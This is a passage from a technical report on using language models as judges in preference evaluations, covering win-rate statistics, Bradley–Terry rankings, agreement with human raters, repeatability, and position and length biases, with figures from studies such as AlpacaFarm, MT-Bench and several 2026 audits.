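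The n in the formula is the number of prompts, not the number of calls to the judge. Arena-Hard collects 1,000 judgements per system, two for each prompt. Both judgements on a prompt compare the same pair of answers, so they should be averaged into one score, which gives an n of 500.

When two systems face the same opponent on the same prompts, the confidence interval for the difference between their win rates is calculated from the prompt-by-prompt differences in score. With 805 prompts and win rates near 50%, the margin of error is 4.9 points if the two systems' scores are uncorrelated and 3.5 points if their correlation is 0.5. The systems' separate intervals aren't enough to calculate this margin because they don't include the correlation.

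None of these intervals accounts for the judge's errors. Suppose people would prefer system A on 60% of prompts, and the judge gets a random 20% of its verdicts wrong. The expected win rate is then 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2, or 56%, and adding prompts only narrows the interval around 56%. Errors that favour one system, perhaps because its answers are longer, can move the win rate to the wrong side of 50%.

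Using several judges helps only if they make different mistakes. Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, took majority votes from 17 language models on comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where users choose between the answers of two anonymous models. The majority vote differed from the recorded human preference on 34% of items. The user's choice may itself have been questionable in some of these cases, but a larger panel wouldn't remove errors its members share.

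### One opponent or many

AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard both compare every system with a single fixed baseline. AlpacaEval uses GPT-4 Turbo as both the baseline and the judge. Its prompts come from *AlpacaFarm*, which assembled them from five public test sets. Arena-Hard uses an older version of GPT-4 as the baseline. GPT-4 Turbo helped select its prompts from 200,000 Chatbot Arena queries by scoring them on qualities such as specificity and the need for expert knowledge. Most of the selected prompts are technical problems, so a win rate on Arena-Hard is weak evidence about story writing, where loss of diversity matters more.

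A fixed baseline is cheap, because adding a system takes only one set of comparisons. The alternative is to compare every system with every other, which means 190 pairs for 20 systems. The Bradley–Terry model then summarises the results by giving each system i a score βᵢ, such that

probability that i beats j = σ(βᵢ − βⱼ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(βᵢ − βⱼ))).

Reward models use the same formula for pairs of answers. Here it applies to whole systems.

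Suppose three systems play 100 comparisons per pair. A beats B 60 times, B beats C 70 times, and A beats C 70 times. The first result alone implies a score difference of ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41, and the second a difference of ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85. Together they predict that A should beat C σ(1.25) of the time, or 78%, which is more than the 70% observed. No three scores fit all the results exactly, so the model chooses the ones that make the results as likely as possible. With C's score set to 0, these are 0.99 for A and 0.71 for B:

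| Pair | Observed | Fitted |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 60% | 57% |
| B against C | 70% | 67% |
| A against C | 70% | 73% |

The fit preserves each system's total number of wins. A won 60 + 70 = 130 comparisons, and the model predicts 57 + 73 = 130. Leaderboards often multiply the scores by 400/ln 10, about 174, to put them on the Elo scale used in chess, where a lead of 100 points corresponds to a 64% chance of winning.

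The fitted result for A against B depends partly on how both did against C. The direct win rate is therefore better evidence when a paper only needs to show that one method beats another.

Arena-Hard also uses the Bradley–Terry model, but the resulting ranking is the same as ranking systems by their win rate against the baseline. Every comparison involves the baseline, so if the baseline's score is 0, a system with win rate w gets a score of ln(w/(1 − w)), which always increases with w.

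The formula also shows why a baseline should be about as strong as the systems under test. Suppose one system beats another 60% of the time. Against a baseline as strong as the weaker system, the stronger system would win 60% of the time and the weaker 50%. Against a baseline that the weaker system beats 95% of the time, the stronger would win 96.6%. With 805 prompts, the first gap is about four standard errors and the second is 1.6. In the first version of AlpacaEval, GPT-4 had a win rate of 95.3% against the baseline, the GPT-3-era model text-davinci-003, according to PyPI.

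### When the judge's preferences form a cycle

The Bradley–Terry model assumes that systems can be placed on a line. Verdicts may not allow this. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each in 60% of comparisons. The ranking then depends entirely on which system is the baseline:

| Baseline | Win rates against it | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| A | C 60%, B 40% | C, A, B |
| B | A 60%, C 40% | A, B, C |
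| C | B 60%, A 40% | B, C, A |

With all three pairs as input, the Bradley–Terry model gives the systems equal scores. This treats them fairly but hides the cycle.

Systems can form a cycle even when the judge's rankings are consistent on every prompt. If the judge ranks the answers A, B, C on a third of prompts, B, C, A on another third, and C, A, B on the rest, then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each on two thirds of prompts. This can happen when systems have different strengths.

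Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, looked for contradictions on individual prompts. They used AlpacaEval's prompts and existing answers from 20 models, and had GPT-4 Turbo compare each pair in both orders, twice per order. Its preferences were non-transitive on 8.5% of prompts for three models of similar strength, and on 4.0% for three models far apart in strength. With GPT-3.5 Turbo as the judge, the rate was between 21% and 23% for every group of models.

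These figures overstate how often the judges' preferences formed a cycle. The study treated probabilities between 0.475 and 0.525 as ties, and it counted a result as non-transitive if, for example, A tied with B, B tied with C, and A beat C. Those verdicts are consistent, since two differences too small to notice can add up to a noticeable one. Without the tie range, the figure for the three similar models fell to 2.9% with GPT-4 Turbo and 2.0% with GPT-3.5 Turbo. A judge that decided every pair by coin toss would produce a cycle on 25% of prompts.

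Most of the non-transitive cases also involved position bias. For the three similar models, there were 217 prompts on which GPT-4 Turbo's preference in every pair stayed the same when the order of the responses was swapped, and only one of these prompts was non-transitive. Of the other 588 prompts, 67 were non-transitive. Xu and colleagues conclude that the judge's reasoning is a second cause, but for these models only one prompt supports that conclusion. Asking the judge to reason before its verdict made it less sensitive to order, but the number of non-transitive prompts rose from 68 to 153.

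After averaging over all prompts, the study found no cycles among the 20 models. One cycle appeared when the team simulated a cheaper procedure that used a single judge call per comparison, with the two responses in random order: Qwen1.5-72B beat Yi-34B, Yi-34B beat Claude 3 Opus, and Claude 3 Opus beat Qwen1.5-72B.

Rankings still changed with the baseline. Using each model in turn as the baseline gave 20 rankings. On average, 61% of models held the same position in any two rankings, but only 20% held the same position in all 20. The second measure is very strict, because a model fails it by swapping places with a model of similar strength even once. Sampling error would cause some of these swaps even if the judge's preferences were transitive, so non-transitivity can't explain them all.

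Comparing all pairs and fitting a Bradley–Terry model brought the ranking closer to Chatbot Arena's, which comes from human votes. The Spearman correlation rose from 0.81 with a single baseline to 0.85. Correcting for answer length helped much more, raising the single-baseline correlation to 0.95.

The team also tested a tournament with fewer matches. A new system first plays a random opponent, then repeatedly plays the opponent whose current score is closest to its own. On a leaderboard of 20 systems, the new system plays five opponents instead of 19, and agreement with Chatbot Arena was nearly identical to that of the full tournament.

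### How one sentence changed DPO's result

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), the paper that introduced DPO, shows how much a judge's template can matter. The paper compared methods for training GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, to summarise Reddit posts. The main alternative to DPO was RLHF with PPO, then the usual reinforcement-learning algorithm. GPT-4 judged the summaries, which were presented in random order.

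To check GPT-4's verdicts, the team also asked people to compare summaries. Each comparison was against a summary from PPO at temperature 0, its best setting. The team prompted GPT-4 with two templates. In the simple one, they asked which summary better covered the most important points. In the concise one, they added "without including unimportant or irrelevant details" and told GPT-4 that a good summary is precise and concise. They tried the concise template because GPT-4 had favoured longer, more repetitive summaries than people did.

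| Win rate against PPO at temperature 0 | DPO | SFT | PPO at temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, simple template | 47% | 27% | 13% |
| GPT-4, concise template | 54% | 32% | 12% |
| People | 58% | 43% | 17% |
| Number of human responses | 272 | 122 | 199 |

DPO lost to PPO with the simple template but won with the concise one. The summaries were the same, so the change in wording moved DPO's win rate from below 50% to above it. The three systems in the table ranked in the same order in every row because the gaps between them were much larger than the effect of the template.

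Sampling error makes the DPO result even less certain. If the 272 responses are independent, the human win rate of 58% has a margin of error of about 6 points, so the true rate is probably above 50%. If GPT-4 judged a similar number of pairs, neither 47% nor 54% is clearly different from 50%.

The paper used the concise template for its main results because that template generally produced win rates closer to the human ones. That is a sensible reason, but the template also favoured the new method. On individual DPO comparisons, however, GPT-4 agreed with people slightly less often with the concise template (67%) than with the simple one (70%). A win rate can move closer to the human figure while agreement falls, because mistakes in opposite directions cancel out in the win rate.

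The same experiment offers a small check on the Bradley–Terry model. Against summaries written by people, DPO won about 61% of comparisons and PPO 57%, both at temperature 0 and with the concise template. From these rates, the formula predicts that DPO would beat PPO 54% of the time. GPT-4 also preferred DPO 54% of the time in the direct comparison, although DPO's temperature there was 0.25.

### A stable ranking from noisy verdicts

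*AlpacaFarm* tested whether simulated judges would rank training methods the same way people do. The team trained LLaMA 7B twice with each of several methods, once on preferences simulated by language models, with simulated judges evaluating the results, and once on human preferences, with crowd workers evaluating them. The judges always compared a model with text-davinci-003, on the 805 prompts that AlpacaEval later adopted. The team didn't train GPT-4, ChatGPT, Davinci001 or the base LLaMA model, so for these only the judges differed.

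| System | Win rate, simulated | Win rate, human |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 79.0% | 69.8% |
| ChatGPT | 61.4% | 52.9% |
| PPO | 46.8% | 55.1% |
| Best-of-1024 sampling | 45.0% | 50.7% |
| Expert iteration (SFT on the best of many samples) | 41.9% | 45.7% |
| SFT on 52,000 examples | 39.2% | 40.7% |
| SFT on 10,000 examples | 36.7% | 44.3% |
| Binary FeedME (SFT on preferred answers) | 36.6% | 37.9% |
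| Davinci001 | 24.4% | 32.5% |
| LLaMA 7B | 11.3% | 6.5% |

The Spearman correlation between the columns is 0.98, and only two neighbouring pairs are in a different order. Individual verdicts were much less reliable. The simulated judges agreed with the majority of three crowd workers 65% of the time, about as often as another crowd worker did (66%).

A judge that gets many individual verdicts wrong can still rank systems correctly, because the ranking averages over many verdicts. Suppose two systems would have win rates of 60% and 40% under a perfect judge, and the actual judge gets a random 35% of verdicts wrong. Their expected win rates are then 53% and 47%. The gap shrinks from 20 points to 6, but the order is the same, and with enough prompts the order becomes clear. This works only if the errors don't depend on which system wrote the answer.

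The correlation of 0.98 is also partly due to the wide range in quality among the systems. Almost any judge would place GPT-4 above an untuned 7-billion-parameter model. The correlation was still high, at 0.94, among the six methods that the team applied itself, but six is a small sample.

One of the two reversals, between the two SFT models, involves differences small enough to be mostly chance. In the other, more serious reversal, simulated judges put ChatGPT almost 15 points ahead of PPO, while people put it 2 points behind. The PPO models in the two columns were trained differently, which may explain part of this disagreement.

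Another test in *AlpacaFarm* limits what we can conclude from the matching rankings. Crowd workers also evaluated the PPO model trained on simulated preferences. It won 43% of comparisons, no better than the 44% for the SFT model it started from, although simulated judges had put PPO 10 points ahead. The ranking predicted which methods would work after retraining on human preferences, but it did not show that people would prefer the models trained in simulation. Those models had been rewarded during training for responses that much the same judges preferred.

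### Judge benchmarks in use in 2026

AlpacaEval's prompts remain in use, and Ahmed and Singh used story prompts from it in 2026. Its public leaderboard, however, is out of date. According to Klu's *What is AlpacaEval?*, a software vendor's reference page, the last official update was in December 2024, so the leaderboard has no frontier models from 2025 or 2026. EvalScope's *alpaca_eval*, the documentation of an evaluation toolkit, still lists GPT-4 Turbo as both the baseline and the default judge.

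Klu considers Arena-Hard and the human-vote ranking on Chatbot Arena (now Arena) better maintained. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena-Hard-Auto* holds results for 72 models on Arena-Hard's 500 prompts, with the original GPT-4 baseline. To test the judges, Ba and colleagues used data including human votes from Chatbot Arena and LLMBar, a set of instruction-following comparisons.

Other papers choose their own prompts, opponent and judge, as Karouzos and colleagues did for Olmo 3. Even two win rates labelled "AlpacaEval" may not be comparable. In August 2025, the software added GPT-4.1 as an optional judge, and Klu warns against comparing results from that option with the published leaderboard, which uses GPT-4 Turbo as the judge.

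## Agreement with people, repeatability and order effects

Win rates from different judges are hard to compare without knowing how good each judge is. The usual check is to give a judge pairs of answers that people have already compared and count how often it picks the same answer they did.

### Raw agreement and Cohen's kappa

Raw agreement is the share of comparisons on which two raters give the same verdict. Some of it comes from luck, since two raters who never read the answers would also agree on some pairs. Cohen's kappa subtracts this part:

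κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ).

Here pₒ is the raw agreement, and pₑ is the agreement expected if each rater assigned labels at random but used each label as often as they actually did. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement.

Suppose a judge and a person agree on 85% of pairs, and each chooses the first answer half the time. By chance, they would both choose the first answer on 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of pairs and both choose the second on another 25%, so pₑ is 0.50 and kappa is 0.35/0.50, or 0.70. If both choose the first answer 80% of the time, pₑ rises to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. The same 85% agreement then gives a kappa of 0.17/0.32, or 0.53.

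Kappa detects a judge that ignores the answers. If people prefer the first answer on 80% of pairs, a judge that always picks the first one has 80% raw agreement and a kappa of 0. The disadvantage is that kappa changes with the test set even when the judge's error rate stays the same. A judge that gets a random 15% of verdicts wrong has a kappa of 0.70 if people's choices split evenly between the first and second answers, and 0.60 if people choose the first answer 80% of the time.

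### MT-Bench in 2023

The best-known agreement figures come from MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions that Zheng and colleagues published in 2023. They collected experts' votes on pairs of answers from six models and compared them with GPT-4's judgments. On the first part of each question, with ties excluded, GPT-4 agreed with an expert 85% of the time, and two experts agreed with each other 81% of the time. With ties included, the figures were 66% and 63%.

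Each expert has personal tastes, so a judge that tracks the typical view can agree with individual experts more often than they agree with one another. GPT-4's higher figure therefore doesn't mean that it judged better than the experts. Disagreement among experts also limits how high a judge's agreement can go. If experts are unanimous on 62% of pairs and evenly split on the rest, two of them agree 81% of the time, and no judge can agree with a randomly chosen expert more often than that. If every pair instead has a majority of about 89%, two experts still agree 81% of the time, but a judge that always sides with the majority reaches 89%. The best possible score on MT-Bench without ties is therefore between 81% and 89%, and GPT-4 was already in that range in 2023.

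### An audit of 21 judges

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges from nine providers in March and April 2026, collecting about 541,000 judgments. They used 2,391 comparisons from MT-Bench and two other test sets, JudgeBench and RewardBench. JudgeBench has 350 pairs in which one answer is objectively correct, on subjects such as mathematics and coding. RewardBench has 2,981 pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer.

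These are the results for seven of the judges. The agreement figures leave out pairs that people called a tie:

| Judge | MT-Bench agreement | MT-Bench kappa (rank) | JudgeBench kappa (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9% | 0.511 (1) | 0.841 (2) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.8% | 0.489 (2) | 0.875 (1) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.1% | 0.465 (5) | 0.283 (20) |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.6% | 0.457 (7) | 0.606 (9) |
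| GPT-4o | 83.2% | 0.451 (8) | 0.309 (18) |
| Minimax M2.7 | 82.8% | 0.430 (17) | 0.715 (5) |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 78.8% | 0.376 (21) | 0.372 (16) |

The highest agreement with people on MT-Bench was 85.1%, about the same as GPT-4's in 2023. Judges have improved since then, but MT-Bench barely reflects this because people disagree with each other too often for a judge to score much above 85%. From GPT-4o to GPT-5.4, kappa rose by 0.006 on MT-Bench and by 0.297 on JudgeBench.

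Llama 3.3 70B ranked 5th on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench. Part of that drop reflects how close the MT-Bench scores are. The judges ranked 5th to 17th are within 0.035 of one another, and sampling error alone is about ±0.03 for a single judge, so their order means little. But Llama is also much worse at telling which answer is right than at predicting which one people will like. On JudgeBench, it picked the correct answer only 66% of the time, where guessing would get 50%.

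Each model used a single prompt template at temperature 0, with any built-in reasoning switched off or restricted. A judge that reasons before its verdict might do better, especially on JudgeBench.

Kappa can change greatly with the order of the answers. The standard software for testing judges on RewardBench puts the preferred answer first in every pair. Raw agreement and chance agreement then both equal the share of pairs in which the judge picks the first answer, so kappa is 0 even for a judge that is right 99% of the time. When Norman and colleagues randomised the order, kappa ranged from 0.62 to 0.90.

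### How much of the gap is chance

The audit's main claim is that raw agreement makes judges look much better than they are. On MT-Bench, raw agreement exceeded kappa by 34 to 41 percentage points for every judge. Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to chance agreement, which they put at about one third because there are three labels (first, second and tie).

Chance agreement of one third is too low to explain the gap. At that level, Gemini 3.1 Pro's 84.9% agreement would give a kappa of (0.849 − 0.333)/0.667, or 0.77, but the reported kappa is 0.511. A kappa of 0.511 would require chance agreement of 69%, which is far too high for three labels used about equally often. Balanced labels also lower chance agreement, as the worked example above shows, whereas the paper says they raise it.

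More likely, the two figures cover different pairs. The 85% agreement figure excludes human ties, while kappa apparently includes them. If chance agreement is one third, a kappa of 0.511 corresponds to raw agreement of about 67% on all pairs. Including ties would then account for about 18 of the 34 points between 85% and 0.51, and the correction for chance would account for the other 16.

Other results fit this explanation. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) compares nine ways to reduce judges' biases. It counts ties on 400 MT-Bench comparisons and reports agreement between 58% and 71%, depending on the judge and the method. The highest figure, 71.0%, came with a kappa of 0.549, which implies chance agreement of 36%. GPT-4's agreement in 2023 also fell by 19 points when Zheng and colleagues included ties. On RewardBench, which has no ties, chance does account for the gap between agreement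 and kappa. Gemini 3.1 Pro's agreement there was 95.6%. With chance agreement of 50%, that gives a kappa of 0.91, close to the reported 0.90.

Judges therefore have more trouble with ties than the 85% suggests, but the low kappas overstate how much this matters for a win rate. Unweighted kappa treats all disagreements as equally serious, whereas calling a tie a win changes a win rate only half as much as calling a loss a win.

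### A judge can repeat itself and be wrong

A judge that always picks the first answer gives the same verdicts on every rerun. But if the better answer comes first in half the pairs, the judge is right only half the time and has a kappa of 0.

Norman and colleagues measured repeatability by running each comparison three to five times with 17 of their judges. They report test–retest reliability, where 1 means identical verdicts in every run, and the position flip rate, which is the share of pairs whose verdict changes when the answers swap places.

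| Judge | Test–retest (MT-Bench) | Flip rate (MT-Bench) | Flip rate (JudgeBench) | JudgeBench kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.992 | 18.9% | 36.7% | 0.289 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.988 | 12.2% | 21.9% | 0.578 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.977 | 3.5% | 2.0% | 0.841 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.958 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 0.875 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.954 | 7.7% | 25.3% | 0.283 |
| Minimax M2.7 | 0.888 | 18.1% | 15.6% | 0.715 |

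Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable of the 17 judges on MT-Bench, but its JudgeBench kappa was the third lowest of all 21 judges. Swapping the order of the answers also changed almost a fifth of its MT-Bench verdicts. Minimax M2.7 was the least repeatable of the 17 but had the fifth-highest JudgeBench kappa.

An earlier study with the same title, *Judging the Judges* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2024), tested 15 judges and found that older models could also give repeatable verdicts that depended on the order of the answers. On a sample of MT-Bench comparisons, Gemini 1.5 Flash gave the same verdict in all three runs of each comparison, but over the full set it picked the same answer in both orders for only 67% of pairs. Rerunning a comparison in the same order can't reveal this dependence.

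### Fifty verdicts on the same pair

Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, studied repeatability in more detail. Each of 29 tasks, from coding to ethics, had one answer from GPT-4o-mini and one from GPT-4o. The paired answers were close in quality by design, with average grades of 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10. Two judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, compared each pair 50 times at temperature 1.

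The flip rate in this study is the share of a judge's 50 verdicts on a pair that differ from its most common verdict. It averaged 13.6% but varied widely between pairs. GPT-4o-mini gave 50 identical verdicts on eight pairs and had a flip rate above 20% on eight others. GPT-4.1-mini's highest rate was 56%, on a reasoning task where its most common verdict was a tie.

The average, about one in seven, is the chance that a single verdict differs from the judge's usual one. Yagubyan reads it as the share of comparisons that would change if someone reran them, but two runs disagree more often than that because either verdict can be the unusual one. The rates the paper lists for each pair imply that two runs would disagree on at least 18% of pairs.

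The study also estimated how many votes it takes to reach a stable verdict. Averaged over easy and hard pairs, a single vote matched the majority of all 50 about 87% of the time. Three votes raised this to 90% and 11 votes to 95%. On the 15 pairs with a flip rate of at least 10%, it took 15 votes to reach 90%, and even 50 were not enough for 95%. Probability explains why voting helps least where verdicts are least stable. If a judge picks one answer 90% of the time, a majority of three votes finds that answer 97% of the time. If it picks one answer 60% of the time, a majority of 11 finds it only 75% of the time.

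Several features of the study limit what these numbers say about other evaluations:

- Both judges are small OpenAI models, and the pairs were harder than average.
- Evaluations often use a temperature near 0. At that setting, the average flip rate fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini.
- The order of the answers changed at random between trials, so the flip rates combine order effects with randomness in the judge's output.
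- The standard for a correct vote was the judge's own majority verdict, so 11 votes make a verdict stable without making it more likely to be right.

The random order also makes the paper's position-bias result hard to interpret. GPT-4o-mini's majority verdict was "A" for 21 of the 29 pairs, which Yagubyan describes as a preference for the first answer. But the paper also uses "A" for the answer that GPT-4o-mini wrote, so the result may instead reflect a preference for the judge's own answers.

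### Repeated votes or more prompts

Repeated votes are useful for getting a reliable verdict on one particular pair. For estimating a win rate, it is usually better to use the same number of judge calls on more prompts. Suppose system A would win 60% of prompts by the judge's majority verdict, and single verdicts differ from the majority 13.6% of the time. With 11 votes on each of 100 prompts, the expected win rate is about 60%, with a standard error of 4.9 points. With one vote on each of 1,100 prompts, noise in the single verdicts lowers the expected win rate to 57.3%, but the standard error is only 1.5 points. A's lead over 50% is therefore about two standard errors in the first design and almost five in the second. The second design also needs more answers from both systems, which may cost more than the judging.

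Majority voting can't correct mistakes that a judge makes every time. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) took the majority of several verdicts from the same model on LLMBar, where one answer is clearly better but the other has some superficial appeal. The smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, got 46.3% right with one vote and 48.2% with five, still below the 50% expected from guessing. The correlation between the errors of repeated votes was at least 0.94 for the Qwen3 models and about 0.7 for the MiniMax models. Combining different models also helped less than it would have if their errors had been independent.

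### Two measurements of position bias

Two studies from 2026 reach very different conclusions about position bias. Norman and colleagues report values from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. Soumik reports 0.04 or less for all five judges tested and calls the bias negligible. Norman and colleagues also tested those five judges and report 0.125 for one of them, Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the choice of judges can't explain the difference.

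Norman and colleagues and Soumik use different scales. Norman and colleagues take the distance between 50% and the share of comparisons that the first answer wins. Soumik subtracts the share that the second answer wins from the share that the first answer wins. Without ties, a judge that picks the first answer 60% of the time therefore scores 0.10 on Norman and colleagues' scale and 0.20 on Soumik's. Converting the results to one scale would make the disagreement larger.

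The test pairs matter more. Soumik gave the judges 50 pairs in which both answers were identical and allowed them to declare a tie, so any judge that notices the answers are the same can score 0. That score rules out the crudest position bias, but it is weak evidence about how a judge treats two different answers of similar quality. With real answers, Soumik found that some judges often reversed their verdicts when the answers swapped places. The paper calls this "position sensitivity" and distinguishes it from position bias.

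Ties seem to have affected the audit's high bias values. Without ties, the bias on the audit's scale can't be more than half the flip rate. For example, if a judge picks the first answer in both orders on 20% of pairs and chooses consistently on the rest, the first answer wins 60% of comparisons and the bias is 0.10. Nine of the 17 judges with both figures exceed this limit, and Qwen 3 8B's bias of 0.192 is larger than its entire flip rate of 0.189. If ties were kept in the total, a judge with no position preference that called 20% of pairs a tie would pick the first answer 40% of the time and also get a bias of 0.10.

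Flip rates are better evidence, since a change of verdict after a swap is a failure however one counts ties. By this measure, the best judges of early 2026 are much less sensitive to order than others, but even they change some verdicts. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 changed 2% to 4% of their verdicts in the audit, while GPT-4o-mini changed 38% on JudgeBench. On LLMBar, Yang and colleagues found that MiniMax-M2.7 changed 14.7% and Qwen3-1.7B 32.0%. Some of these changes are random, particularly for MiniMax-M2.7, which also changes verdicts when the order stays the same. Qwen3-8B hardly ever does that, so nearly all of its flips come from the order.

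Position bias is worst when the two answers are close in quality. Shi and colleagues measured the quality gap between two systems by how far the win rate was from 50%, and found that judges became more consistent as the gap grew. Comparisons of alignment methods often have this problem, because two versions of a method, trained from the same base model on similar data, tend to give similar answers.

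### What swapping the order fixes

Swapping the order of the answers and averaging the two verdicts stops either system from benefiting from its position, but it doesn't recover the verdicts an unbiased judge would have given.

Suppose systems A and B answer 100 prompts. On 60 of them the difference is clear, and the judge correctly gives A 35 wins and B 25. On the other 40 the answers are close, and the judge always picks whichever comes first. People would prefer A on 28 of these and B on 12.

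| How the comparison is run | A's win rate |
|---|---|
| A always first | 75% |
| A always second | 35% |
| Both orders, with a tie counted as half | 55% |
| People | 63% |

Judging in both orders turns all 40 close prompts into ties, so A gets 20 points from them instead of the 28 people would have given it. This removes the 40-point difference between the two fixed orders, but A's measured lead is still too small.

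When each pair is judged in both orders, a large order effect shows up as a high share of inconsistent verdicts. A paper that reports only the final win rate omits that share. A 55% win rate is much better evidence from a judge that is consistent on 95% of pairs than from one that is consistent on 60%.

Whether swapping looks harmful depends on how ties are scored. Soumik's procedure recorded a tie whenever the two orders gave different winners. This raised agreement with people by 0.7 to 4.7 points on MT-Bench, but lowered it for all five judges on LLMBar, by 1.5 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 11.1 for GPT-4o. LLMBar always has a better answer, so a tie counts as a mistake. When a judge is right in only one order, a single call would get half of such pairs right, but all of them count as mistakes once they become ties. If a tie earned half a point, as it does in most win rates, swapping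 would leave the expected score unchanged. Soumik's advice to avoid swapping on such data is therefore reasonable for picking a winner on each pair, but doesn't apply to win rates.

Swapping the order of the answers also has no effect on preferences unrelated to order. A judge biased toward long answers will choose the longer one in either position, so its choices will appear consistent.

### Judging research proposals

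A model that agrees with people about chatbot answers may not agree with them on harder judgements. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models prefer the same AI safety research proposals as experienced researchers do. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' labels on 60% of 92 pairs. The estimate for people was 77%.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety graded them from 1 to 5. They first graded alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their grades. The benchmark keeps only pairs of proposals for which one researcher reported strong confidence and gave grades at least two points apart. For the human estimate, Baig and colleagues compared these labels with grades from researchers who had not taken part in the same discussion.

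With 92 pairs, pure guessing would usually score between 40% and 60%. Fable 5's result is at the edge of that range, and the other 18 models' results are inside it. The best of 19 guessers would often do about as well as Fable 5. But Fable 5's score rose with reasoning effort, from 48% at the lowest setting to 60% at the highest, and it rose by as much when the model graded proposals one at a time, which suggests its result isn't just luck. The human figure is also uncertain, by about nine points either way, and somewhat more because the same proposal can appear in up to ten pairs.

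Part of the problem was that swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probability of preferring one of them by up to 25 percentage points. Baig and colleagues averaged over both orders, but the models with the largest shifts still tended to score lower, which would be expected if averaging removes the bias but doesn't restore the lost judgement.

The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to focus on this. Removing the question from the prompt raised accuracy by 17 percentage points on pairs of proposals written for the same question, but there were only 18 such pairs, so the gain was about three more correct choices.

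A reader of the *TASTE* post on LessWrong objected that neither side had enough time to form a considered opinion. The schedule gave researchers about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion. More time might raise both scores and would probably change the labels.

### When people disagree for good reasons

Before discussion, the researchers' grades implied the same preference only 53% of the time, barely more than chance. Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and classified the causes of disagreement. In 17% of cases one researcher had misread the proposal, in 6% both found the text confusing, and in 9% one didn't know about relevant earlier work. Another 23% came from different expectations, such as how well a technique would generalise, and 21% from different views on how much importance, tractability and novelty should count.

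Discussion can clear up a misreading, but two competent researchers may still value novelty differently. Similarly, with everyday prompts, one user wants a short answer and another wants every detail. An agreement score with one label per pair doesn't separate these differences in preference from errors. If 60% of people prefer one answer and 40% the other, even a judge that always picks the answer most people prefer will disagree with a randomly chosen person 40% of the time.

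A judge's kappa is easier to interpret next to the kappa between people on the same data. Yang and colleagues report both for two test sets. On PandaLM, a set of general instructions, the best judge had a kappa of 0.75, compared with 0.92 between people. On a set of graded answers to technical questions, the best judge's kappa was lower, at 0.62, but it exceeded the 0.56 between people.

Another common solution is to filter out disputed pairs. In TASTE, keeping only confident judgements after discussion raised agreement between researchers from 53% to 68%, and requiring a two-point difference in grades raised it to 83% on the few same-question pairs that remained. Filtering gives cleaner labels, but the test then covers only pairs on which people mostly agree. Leaving out ties on MT-Bench has a similar effect. A judge that does well on such pairs may still be unreliable on the close pairs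 that matter when comparing two similar training methods.

A judge that always picks the answer most people prefer can still produce a misleading win rate. Suppose that on every prompt, 60% of people prefer system A's answer. The judge gives A a win rate of 100%, although people prefer A's answer only 60% of the time. Recording the judge's probability for each answer, as AlpacaEval does, would avoid this if those probabilities matched the shares of people who prefer each answer. Checking whether they match requires several human votes per pair. Norman and colleagues did not test the accuracy of such probabilities, because most providers in their audit don't reveal them.

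Some traits have no agreed label. In *EigenBench*, Chang et al. (2026) designed a method that ranks models on values about which reasonable judges may differ, without using correct labels. They checked the results against human judgements of the same models. This kind of check tests the ranking as a whole, so it can succeed even if people disagree about many individual answers.

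## Preferences for length, formatting and the judge's own outputs

A judge can agree with people on most pairs and still favour long answers or bullet points. This preference distorts the win rate when one system produces them more often than the other. Suppose people like two systems equally well, and on 20% of prompts the judge ignores the content and picks the longer answer. If each system writes the longer answer half the time, the errors cancel and the win rate is 50%. If system A writes the longer answer on 90% of prompts, its win rate is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9, or 58%.

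Preference training tends to make answers longer, and the examples used in SFT shape the layout and tone of a model's later answers. The two systems in a comparison of alignment methods therefore often differ in the same way on most prompts, so a judge's bias repeatedly favors one of them.

### How much of RLHF's gain came with length

In an early measurement, reported in *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained LLaMA 7B by RLHF with PPO on three sets of preferences: human choices between long answers to questions (WebGPT), upvotes on technical answers (Stack), and synthetic preferences about conversations (RLCD).

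RLHF raised the average reward on all three, but it also made the answers longer. To separate the two effects, the team grouped the answers by length, in 20-token ranges, and compared the rewards of SFT and RLHF answers within each group. The average difference, weighted by group size, is the reward gain at equal length.

They also trained models with a reward that ignored content, 1 − |length/L − 1|, which is highest when an answer has exactly the target length L. *AlpacaFarm*'s simulated judges then compared each model with the SFT model on 500 prompts. As another baseline, they sampled eight answers from the SFT model and kept the longest.

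| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens, SFT | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average tokens, RLHF | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of reward gain at equal length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate against SFT: RLHF | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate against SFT: length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |
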